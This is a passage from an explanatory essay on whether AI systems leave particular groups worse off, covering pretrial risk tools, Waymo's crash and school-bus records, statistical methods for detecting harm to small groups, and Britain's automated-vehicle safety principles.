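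But the guarantee protects equality between the groups without protecting the people in them. With the 90% tool, at worst, white defendants gain and Black defendants stay where they were. With the 70% tool, a judge who follows the advice only for white defendants will narrow the gap by jailing more harmless people, which is levelling down. Advice that would release 80% of both groups avoids both problems, because no combination of following and ignoring it can widen the gap or reduce either group's chance of release. A court that wanted to protect every group should therefore also require that the advice never be harsher than the judge on harmless defendants.

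Ge and colleagues proved that it can be impossible for advice to treat groups equally in itself, avoid widening the gap between them when a judge follows only some of it, and be more accurate than the judge. If a judge already treats the groups equally, the only advice certain not to create a gap is a copy of the judge's own decisions. In simulations with Virginia's sentencing data, however, advice designed to stay fair when followed selectively did well on both accuracy and fairness across 170 judges with very different habits.

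### Whether any tool has beaten judges overall

No pretrial tool in use has been shown to outperform judges on average. In the only randomised trial, the PSA did not improve decisions, and replacing the judge with it would probably have led to more needless bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation gives good reason to think a better tool could outperform judges, but its result is a prediction about a system no court has tried. Even someone who would deploy any tool that reduces total harm, regardless of its effects on particular groups, does not yet have a strong case for deploying one here.

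A trial of a better model would help. It should include many judges and randomly select the cases in which they see the model's advice. Researchers would also need to learn how the defendants whom judges now jail would behave if released. Judges could identify cases in which they are undecided and release a random share of those defendants. Nobody would be jailed for the sake of the research, but the public would bear some extra risk. The trial should count days in jail, missed court dates and violent crimes separately.

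It would also have to be much larger than the Wisconsin trial to protect small groups. Non-white women made up 8% of the cases there, or about 150 people. If they committed violent crimes at the overall rate of 5%, the researchers had only about eight such crimes to assess whether the tool served those women, or their victims, better or worse than the judge did.

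## Driverless cars: are the groups at risk safer than with human drivers?

Unlike today's pretrial tools, Waymo's driverless cars clearly do better than people on average. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to figures Waymo released in September, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table covers crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault.

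| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It then raises the human count of injury crashes because an estimated 32% are never reported to police. This last adjustment has only a modest effect on the comparison. Without it, the expected total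 would fall from about 1,020 to about 690, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than expected.

The benchmark is the average of all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones in old cars. The European panel wanted a comparison with cars that have the same modern safety features, and a study of insurance claims that Swiss Re conducted with Waymo comes close to that. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Waymo has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare with its own, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The figures therefore can't show whether its cars match a careful and competent driver, the standard that British law uses.

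Some of Waymo's cars travel with nobody inside who could be hurt, but that can't explain the whole result, because crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%. The low crash rate weakens Zipper's worry that pleasant taxis will add enough traffic to cancel the safety gain. At this rate, Waymos would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose.

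A more serious limitation is that Waymo keeps changing its software, as Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Miles that older versions drove may be a poor guide to the current one, and a new fault could take a long time to show up in the total.

### An outside check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is the best independent evidence. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. About 160 (22%) qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo driving itself. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured someone was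 81% lower than human drivers', a reduction almost the same as the company's own estimate.

The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes varied a great deal between cities:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin result is little cause for concern, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and had few crashes to count. The San Francisco result is more puzzling, since Waymo's own figures are best there. The two columns cover different crashes in different years, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may raise the rate for human drivers more in San Francisco than elsewhere. The overall direction is much better established than the figure for any one city.

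Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

The study also helps explain why rear-end crashes fell least. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. People driving behind a Waymo therefore seem to benefit least in these figures.

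### Which groups the figures can show

On city streets, Waymo passes the European panel's test for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because each group faces less risk than with human drivers. Its passengers also appear to be safer, since airbags inflated in its cars about 95% less often than in human-driven ones. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Waymo does not break its results down by age, skin tone or disability, but its pedestrian total limits how much worse off a large group could be. Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Even if all seven had involved children, children would still be safer with Waymo if they would have been involved in more than seven of the 93 (about 8%), which is plausible. Wheelchair users probably account for a much smaller share of pedestrian crashes, so the total cannot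 rule out a large increase in their risk.

Waymo could close this gap fairly easily for children. Police usually record an injured person's age, so the company could compare crashes with child pedestrians the same way it compares crashes with pedestrians in general. Comparisons by skin tone or disability would be harder, because crash records often leave them out.

Some researchers have instead tested software that detects pedestrians in images. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran eight such programs on 8,311 images of real streets, after labelling the people in them by apparent age, sex and skin tone. The share of children the programs missed was about 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. An early version of the paper also reported a gap of 7.5 points between people with light and dark skin, but the abstract of the later version omits that figure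 and emphasizes age.

These were research programs that looked at single camera images. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they track a person over many moments. Suppose a program misses 50% of children and 30% of adults in any one image. If its errors were independent, it would miss a child in ten images in a row about 0.1% of the time, and an adult almost never. Real errors are not independent, because a child behind a parked car is hidden in every image, so the program would miss people more often than that. But the gap between children and adults could still be much smaller on the road than in single images.

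Like most studies of bias in medical AI, this one includes no human baseline, and human drivers overlook small children too.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October.

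The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin to check recordings from its own buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found Waymo cars passing its buses in incidents that none of its drivers had mentioned. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

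Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses. An update that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, it could wrongly calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive off. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

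On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that updates were in place, but the district recorded five more violations after that letter. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the updates. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, but Waymo refused. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding buses whose positions appear in tracking apps.

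The violations continued after every car had the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, on an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Human drivers therefore did worse than the car at first, and the car passed the children because of a human employee's error.

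Another incident two days later involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. A Waymo passed a bus again on 25 March while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency has not yet decided whether the fix was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

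### Whether children are worse off

Harris (2026) calculates that one Waymo in four illegally passed a school bus in Austin, compared with about one in 263 ordinary vehicles in the area, a 65-fold difference. Waymo had very few cars and received 25 tickets between August 2025 and March 2026. Human drivers illegally pass the city's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The figure was 10,000 to 12,000 before the district put cameras on its buses in 2024.

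That comparison is unfair to Waymo in at least two ways. A taxi drives much further than a private car, and many of the 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin rarely go near one of the district's buses. If Waymos drove five times as far as other vehicles, and only a quarter of those other vehicles ever met a bus, the difference would shrink from 65-fold to about threefold. But distance alone cannot explain a 65-fold difference. An ordinary American car covers about 12,000 miles a year, and a Waymo would have to average 89 miles per hour day and night to cover 65 times as much. Waymo's cars probably broke this law more often per mile than human drivers did.

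School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* quotes a Waymo spokesperson's claim that the company's "safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". This could be true even if the cars illegally pass school buses more often than human drivers do, because they might pass slowly and brake promptly if a child steps out. By March 2026 no Waymo had hit a child in Austin, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). But with no injuries to compare, the claim is unproven.

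Tickets also affect a company differently from a human driver. Harris reports that only 1% of Austin drivers who get a ticket for passing a bus do it again. Waymo paid every ticket on time, but its cars kept passing buses. Because the cars share their software, they can all repeat a fault until engineers remove it. A fix that worked would have stopped the whole fleet from passing buses again, which no ticket can do for all human drivers.

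On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA found that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said that the child suddenly came out from behind an SUV and that its car braked faster than a human driver could have. That may be right, but it compares the car with a person already driving at the same speed in the same place. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars near a school might have slowed earlier.

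### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's crash figures leave out freeways, so they provide no evidence about the safety of people who work there. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the zones or had prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

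The new software did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

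Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. It then suspended freeway trips in every other market too, but kept serving city streets. Potter reported on 18 November, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that the department wanted proof that the cars could reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and had given no date for lifting the ban.

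The absence of injuries is a weak objection to the order, because waiting for injuries would have left road workers at risk while the regulator gathered evidence. Three more entries after a recall are also good evidence that the recall had not worked.

A better objection is that human drivers enter construction zones too, sometimes drunk or at high speed, and the department published no comparison. Without Waymo's freeway mileage and a count of how often human drivers do this, nobody outside the company can tell whether road workers were safer around its cars than around human drivers.

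### What the four positions would have advised

| Position | School buses in Austin | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Release whatever reduces total harm | Keep driving, but steer clear of buses where this costs little | Depends on freeway crash rates that Waymo has not published |
| Make no group worse off | Stop at pick-up and drop-off times until Waymo shows that children are no worse off | Stay off freeways until Waymo shows the same for road workers |
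| Require equal performance | Withdraw the cars until they protect children as well as everyone else | Withdraw them until they protect road workers as well as everyone else |
| Release only where the system works | Agree to the district's request | Close freeways to the cars and keep them on city streets |

A rough calculation for Austin shows why someone who wanted to minimize total harm might side with Waymo. Its cars there have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If stopping the cars at bus times for a school year shifted a million miles of travel to human drivers, it would cause about 2.7 more injury crashes. At 1.5 violations a week for 36 weeks, it would also prevent 54 illegal passes. Stopping the cars would therefore reduce injuries only if more than about one in 20 of those passes would have hurt a child.

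Many injury crashes are minor, so someone might count an injury to a child at a bus stop as ten times as bad as the average one. The threshold would then be one pass in 200. But if human drivers' passes were that dangerous, they would injure about 35 children a year in Austin, and the district would surely have said so. This is a reason not to stop the cars altogether, but Waymo still has no excuse for rejecting less drastic precautions, such as avoiding streets where a tracking app shows a bus, which would protect children and keep nearly all the benefit.

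Whether Waymo's cars in Austin satisfy the rule that no group may lose depends on the choice of groups. Pedestrians as a whole are much safer around these cars, but the rule should protect children at bus stops, because a company could easily have tested for that group. A test with stopped school buses before the August 2025 update might have caught the fault.

Requiring equal performance would have led to roughly 840 more injury crashes so far, because the reductions in injury crashes range from 48% to 93% and a regulator would have had to wait for them to match. There is little sign that Waymo treated children or road workers as less important than other people, though its refusal in Austin gave parents some reason to wonder. The priority view expresses the concern better. Road workers and children waiting for a bus get no ride in return for the risk, and a child can lose many more years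 of healthy life to an injury than an adult can, so a regulator could reasonably accept slightly more injuries overall to protect them.

Selective deployment suits both cases unusually well, because a car's software can identify a freeway or a time of day far more reliably than it can identify the people at risk. But passengers who wanted a freeway trip may take a human-driven car instead, and road workers will still face human drivers. Waymo accepted these drawbacks when it stopped freeway trips, even in states where nobody had ordered it to, yet it refused when Austin's school district asked for a pause of a few hours a day. The district had no power to enforce its request, while California's regulator could restrict the company's permit.

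## How much data it takes to detect harm to a small group

Regulators need to know how the system treats a group's members before they can apply any of the four positions to that group. Small groups produce few cases, so a system may have no recorded harm to a group only because it has handled too few cases from that group for harm to show up.

### The rule of three

Suppose human drivers would have had *E* crashes of some kind over the distance that a company's cars have driven. Divide that distance into *n* short stretches. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a crash on each stretch is *E*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them safely is

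(1 − *E*/*n*)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᴱ

Researchers conventionally rule out a possibility at 95% confidence if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. When three crashes are expected, the chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a record with no crashes shows that the cars are safer than human drivers only if human drivers would have had about three or more. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons the same rule. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could have a death rate as high as 3%.

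By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have none about 30% of the time, so this result proves little by itself. By the end of June, the estimate for human drivers had risen to about 1.9 and Waymo still had no serious crashes, which lowers that chance to 15%. In Austin, where human drivers would have had about 3.6 and Waymo had none, the chance is about 3%, so the Austin result passes the test.

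The rule gives an upper limit on the crash rate, rather than an estimate of it. For Atlanta, that limit is 3 ÷ 8.6, or 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A regulator who compared those two numbers would keep the cars out, even though Waymo had 95% fewer serious crashes across all its cities. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule can distort comparisons between options in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information, because deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people base decisions on them.

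Evidence from elsewhere is less helpful for a small group, since the worry is that the group differs from everyone else. Suppose a group accounts for 1% of pedestrian injuries. Human drivers would have had 93 pedestrian injury crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, so fewer than one would have involved this group. To show that it injures the group less often than human drivers do, Waymo would need to drive about 3.2 times as far, or 875 million miles in total, without injuring anyone in the group. At about 4 million miles a week, that would take nearly three more years. A single injury would lengthen the wait, because the number of crashes with this group expected from human drivers would then have to reach 4.7 instead of 3.

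### The same calculation for a diagnostic test

A study of medical AI needs enough sick patients from the group, but most of the people it tests will be healthy. The table assumes that the group makes up 1% of all patients and that 10% of the group have the disease.

| Aim of the study | Sick patients in the group | Group members | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the AI misses under 10% of cases, if it misses none in the study | 30 | 300 | 30,000 |
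| Measure the share of cases it finds to within 5 points, if that share is near 90% | 139 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting that it misses 5 points more cases than doctors | 470 | 4,700 | 470,000 |

The first row is the rule of three, since 3 ÷ 30 is 10%. The second uses a standard formula, in which *S* is the share of cases found and *h* the margin of error:

sick patients needed = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *h*²

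Walston and colleagues made this calculation for tuberculosis software and concluded that 14 of 21 published datasets may be too small even to compare men with women. The last row assumes that doctors and the AI judge the same patients, with only the AI missing the disease in 10% of cases and only the doctors missing it in 5%. This comparison shows whether a group is worse off with the AI than with doctors, and it needs the most data.

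Many audits have far too little data to detect harm to a small group. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, simulated how often researchers would detect a true 5-point gap between two groups' error rates. They would detect it 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the audit's 78 subgroups had 8,000 patients. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In a group that small, a finding of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the error rates are equal.

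Recruiting directly from the group reduces the number of people needed from 140,000 to 1,400. If several hospitals pool their stored scans, researchers need just 139 known cases, though those cases may be easier to diagnose than typical ones. Random sampling also yields few people from small groups when researchers build a model. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney-injury model for which a standard method recommends at least 511 patients, of whom about 13 would be Asian. Engineers can't ethically put wheelchair users in front of cars to collect crash data, so they have to use test tracks, dummies and simulations.

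### Testing many groups produces false alarms

Suppose an AI is exactly as good as doctors in each of 100 separate groups, and a researcher tests every group for harm at the 5% level. On average, five tests will wrongly indicate harm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a journalist who reported only the worst result could make almost any system appear to harm some group.

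The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests uses a 0.05% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses more real harm. A milder correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The table shows roughly what each method would find if the AI harmed 10 of the 100 groups and an uncorrected test had an 80% chance of detecting each one.

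| Method | Harmed groups found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level for every group | 8 | 4.5 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2 | 0.05 |
| 5% level, then a second test of flagged groups on new patients | 6.4 | 0.2 |

A second test on new patients works best here, though it requires more data. If new patients are unavailable, how strict the correction should be depends on what happens to a flagged group. A lenient correction makes sense if the hospital will only have a doctor check the AI's results, but a stricter one is better if patients will lose access to a helpful system.

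A group can have no injuries by chance, even if the AI is no safer than human service. To be 95% confident that this didn't happen in any of 100 groups with clean records, a company would need enough data that human service would be expected to cause 7.6 injuries in each group, rather than the 3 needed for a single group. With 7.6 expected injuries, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁷·⁶, or about 0.0005 per group, which adds up to about 5% across 100 groups.

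Statisticians can also make estimates for small groups steadier by pooling them with the overall result:

pooled rate = *w* × group's rate + (1 − *w*) × overall rate, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of sick patients in the group, and *m* is larger when groups tend to resemble each other. Suppose *m* is 60 and the AI misses 10% of cases overall. If it misses 5 of 20 cases in one group, the observed miss rate is 25%, but the pooled estimate is about 14%. If it misses 150 of 600, the observed rate is the same, but the pooled estimate is about 24%. Pooling gives better estimates on average, but its estimates are too low for the groups that matter most here, small ones that the AI fails for reasons specific to them.

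When a group is too small to test, an auditor should report the question of harm as unresolved. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a system's decisions about a group of a given size must be before a test can confirm a disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. A score of zero can therefore mean that there is no gap or that the group is too small to confirm one. The paper's training method largely ignores gaps that lack strong evidence. This keeps developers from trying to correct gaps that are due to chance, but the groups with the fewest records will get the least help.

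### Groups that nobody listed

A single diagnosis can cover several kinds of case. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is guessing. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had already been treated with a chest drain. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the untreated ones, which can be fatal.

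Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subclasses:

- Experts can list them in advance and label the test images. This showed that a hip-fracture model found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. Experts will miss any subclass they do not think of.
- A radiologist can look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the problem with chest drains came to light. Rare patterns are easy to overlook.
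- A clustering program can group similar images. It partly separated the X-rays with drains from those without, but found nothing useful in a set of bone X-rays.

Even a confirmed gap can be hard to measure precisely. The test included only 38 subtle hip fractures, so the true share of these fractures that the model finds could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

A cluster's low accuracy can be misleading. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cluster of 738 skin lesions on which a cancer model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were cancers, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms, and the model may have caught every cancer. The clustering program also used the model's own predictions, so this cluster may consist largely of lesions the model had flagged as cancer. Clustering can also miss real groups.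 *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that developers train models to disregard irrelevant differences, such as how a technician took the image. Clusters based on a model's internal data may therefore not separate images by those differences, even when they cause errors.

### Rich-subgroup auditing

If records include people's traits, a program can search through combinations of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why checking one trait at a time is not enough. In a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, a system could flag every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. Checking race alone or sex alone would reveal no disparity, because the system flags half of each race and half of each sex.

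Their method starts with a defined family of groups, such as every combination of the listed traits. An auditing program looks for the group that the model treats most unequally, a learning program adjusts the model, and the two repeat this many times. For false positives, the finished model must satisfy, for every group *g* in the family,

*α*(*g*) × *β*(*g*) ≤ *γ*

where *α* is the share of the population who belong to *g* and do not have the condition, *β* is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall rate, and *γ* is a limit that the developer chooses. If *γ* is 0.01 and *α* is 50%, the group's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 points. If *α* is 1%, it can differ by 100 points, so the guarantee gives that group no protection at all.

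A developer can protect smaller groups by lowering *γ*, but this takes far more data. With *d* yes-or-no traits, a sample proportional to *d*/*ε*² is enough to estimate *α* × *β* to within *ε* for every combination of traits at once. Detecting a 10-point difference where *α* is 1% requires an *ε* of about 0.001, which means a million records per trait, ignoring constants. A researcher who already suspected a particular group could test it with far fewer records.

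Kearns and colleagues also proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient program can always find the worst-treated group. Ordinary learning methods often find a badly treated group in practice, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In a follow-up on four real datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), they found that models with equal false positive rates across groups defined by one trait often still treated groups defined by several traits unequally. Their method reduced this inequality with a small loss of accuracy. However, they measured all of this on the training data, and the datasets had only 396 to 2,053 records, so some of the inequality may have been noise.

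These audits look for groups that fare worse than other groups. A hospital could use the same kind of search to find groups that fare worse with the AI than with a doctor. It would score each case +1 if only the AI got it wrong and −1 if only the doctor did, then look for the group with the highest total. It would have to confirm the result on new patients, because the group that looks worst may look that way partly by chance.

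### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a group and still be unfair to people within it. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low score, based on the community's average, which would hurt the members who would repay a loan. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be approximately calibrated in every group in a large family, including overlapping ones. Their algorithm finds a group and a score level where the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more such errors.

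Such corrections barely reduce overall accuracy, so multicalibration avoids the levelling down that often comes with equalizing error rates. But it doesn't make error rates equal or show that the system is better than a doctor. If the inputs contain little information about a group's health, its members can get scores that are perfectly calibrated but vague.

The guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum size. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' result, lowering that minimum from 10% of the population to 1% multiplies the data required by about 32, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the family of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, the best possible method needs about eight times as much data to halve the error, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.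 The paper's measure of error weights each group by its size, so small groups again get weaker protection unless the developer sets a very low error limit.

### Who should bear the uncertainty

Someone has to bear the risk when the data are inconclusive. Requiring the developer to prove that a system is safe for every group gives it a reason to collect data, which usually only the developer can do. But for the pedestrian group above, that proof would take 875 million miles of driving, which the company could not do without permission to operate. Meanwhile, the group would lose any benefit from the cars, which may well be safer for its members than human drivers are.

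Requiring critics to prove harm is worse for small groups. Over Waymo's first 271 million miles, critics would have needed at least four injuries in that pedestrian group to show harm at the 5% level. If the cars had tripled the group's risk, the chance of seeing that many would have been only about 31%. Requiring critics to prove harm would also give a company a reason not to record who its victims were.

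Staged release is a compromise. The developer starts with a few hospitals or streets and expands only while the results stay acceptable. A regulator who tests the results at the 5% level every month will eventually get a false alarm, for the same reason that testing many groups produces them. One solution is to stop the system when

2ˣ × e⁻ᴱ ≥ 20

where *x* is the number of injuries so far and *E* is the number that human service would have caused. The left side compares how likely the record would be if the system were twice as dangerous as people with how likely it would be if they were equally dangerous. However often the regulator checks, the chance of ever stopping a system that is no worse than people is at most 5%. If human service would have caused three injuries by now, the ninth injury stops the system.

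Under this rule, the regulator still detects harm only after people get hurt. A system twice as dangerous as people would cause about eight extra injuries, on average, before the regulator stopped it. In the pedestrian group, stopping it would take more than ten years at Waymo's mid-2026 pace. The regulator should therefore also monitor warning signs that are more frequent than injuries, such as near-collisions. Austin's school district found the problem with stopped buses by counting illegal passes, without waiting for a car to hit a child.

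It is probably fairest to make developers pay for every reasonably cheap test, including direct recruitment from small groups, and to use staged release for the uncertainty that remains. Regulators also do not need 95% confidence to act. If there is a 30% chance that an AI harms a group and a doctor can recheck its results cheaply, the hospital should arrange the recheck.

### Software that changes faster than the evidence

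All these calculations assume the system stays the same while the evidence accumulates. Waymo combines miles from many software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. Waymo says that before it releases a version, it tests it against set criteria to decide whether it is safe enough, and that it later uses crash records to check that this process works.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show, by the rule of three, that a new software version has a lower serious crash rate than human drivers. For injuries to the group that accounts for 1% of pedestrian injuries, it would need more than four years without one. If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, human drivers would be expected to injure about 0.08 people in that group over the miles each version drove. The European panel wanted each update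 to meet its safety requirement separately, but nobody could show from crash records that an update did so for a group this small.

Records from earlier versions are still useful if an update changed nothing that affects the group, but engineers can be wrong about that. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came from an update. Requiring every version to pass a fixed set of tests for known groups would offer more protection. If a car passes 300 varied tests with stopped buses, its failure rate in tests like those is probably below 1%, though passing 300 near-copies of one scene would be much weaker evidence.

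Medical developers have an easier task because they can run each new version on the same stored scans and see which patients it gets wrong that the previous version got right. They can therefore test many updates on the same 139 cases from a small group. But a developer who keeps adjusting the software until it does well on those cases will learn less and less from them about how it performs on other patients, so an independent body should keep some of the scans hidden from developers.

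## What the law asks about groups

Some laws apply to an AI system's overall results, and others to differences in its results between groups. A third kind requires developers or users to take certain steps without requiring a particular result. Britain's law on driverless cars began with two tests of overall safety, and the government now proposes to add some protection for groups.

### Britain's two safety tests

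Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Transport Secretary must write a statement of safety principles and use it to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The first aim is stricter than beating the average driver. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and people who can drive well but don't always do so. Its draft principles say that any comparison should use British drivers who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules, in similar places. Waymo's comparison with all American drivers would not meet that standard.

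Suppose over some distance average drivers injure 10 people, careful and competent drivers injure 6, and an automated car injures 8. Replacing average drivers with the car would make the roads safer, but the car would fail the first aim. A car that injured 5 would meet the first aim but fail the second if people travelled more than two miles in it for every mile of human driving it replaced. The second aim covers Zipper's worry about extra traffic, which a comparison per mile leaves out.

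The department considered a standard higher than "careful and competent" but rejected it. Nobody had defined such a standard, and the department expected it to delay cars that might save lives.

### Whether the draft protects particular road users

Neither aim in the Act mentions groups. Cycling UK's *Self-driving vehicles* warns that cars could become better than people at avoiding other cars long before they can predict what pedestrians and cyclists will do. If the government licensed cars on their overall record, it could approve ones that make their occupants safer but pedestrians and cyclists less safe. Waymo's results for cyclists and pedestrians suggest that this need not happen, but they come from one company in American cities.

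According to PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory council on transport safety, the government had promised in notes published with the bill that the statement would include a principle of equality and fairness, so that automated vehicles would not "adversely impact vulnerable road users". The June 2026 draft has two principles on the subject. Principle 6 says that vehicles should improve road safety "for all", which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Principle 7 says they should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and lists pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

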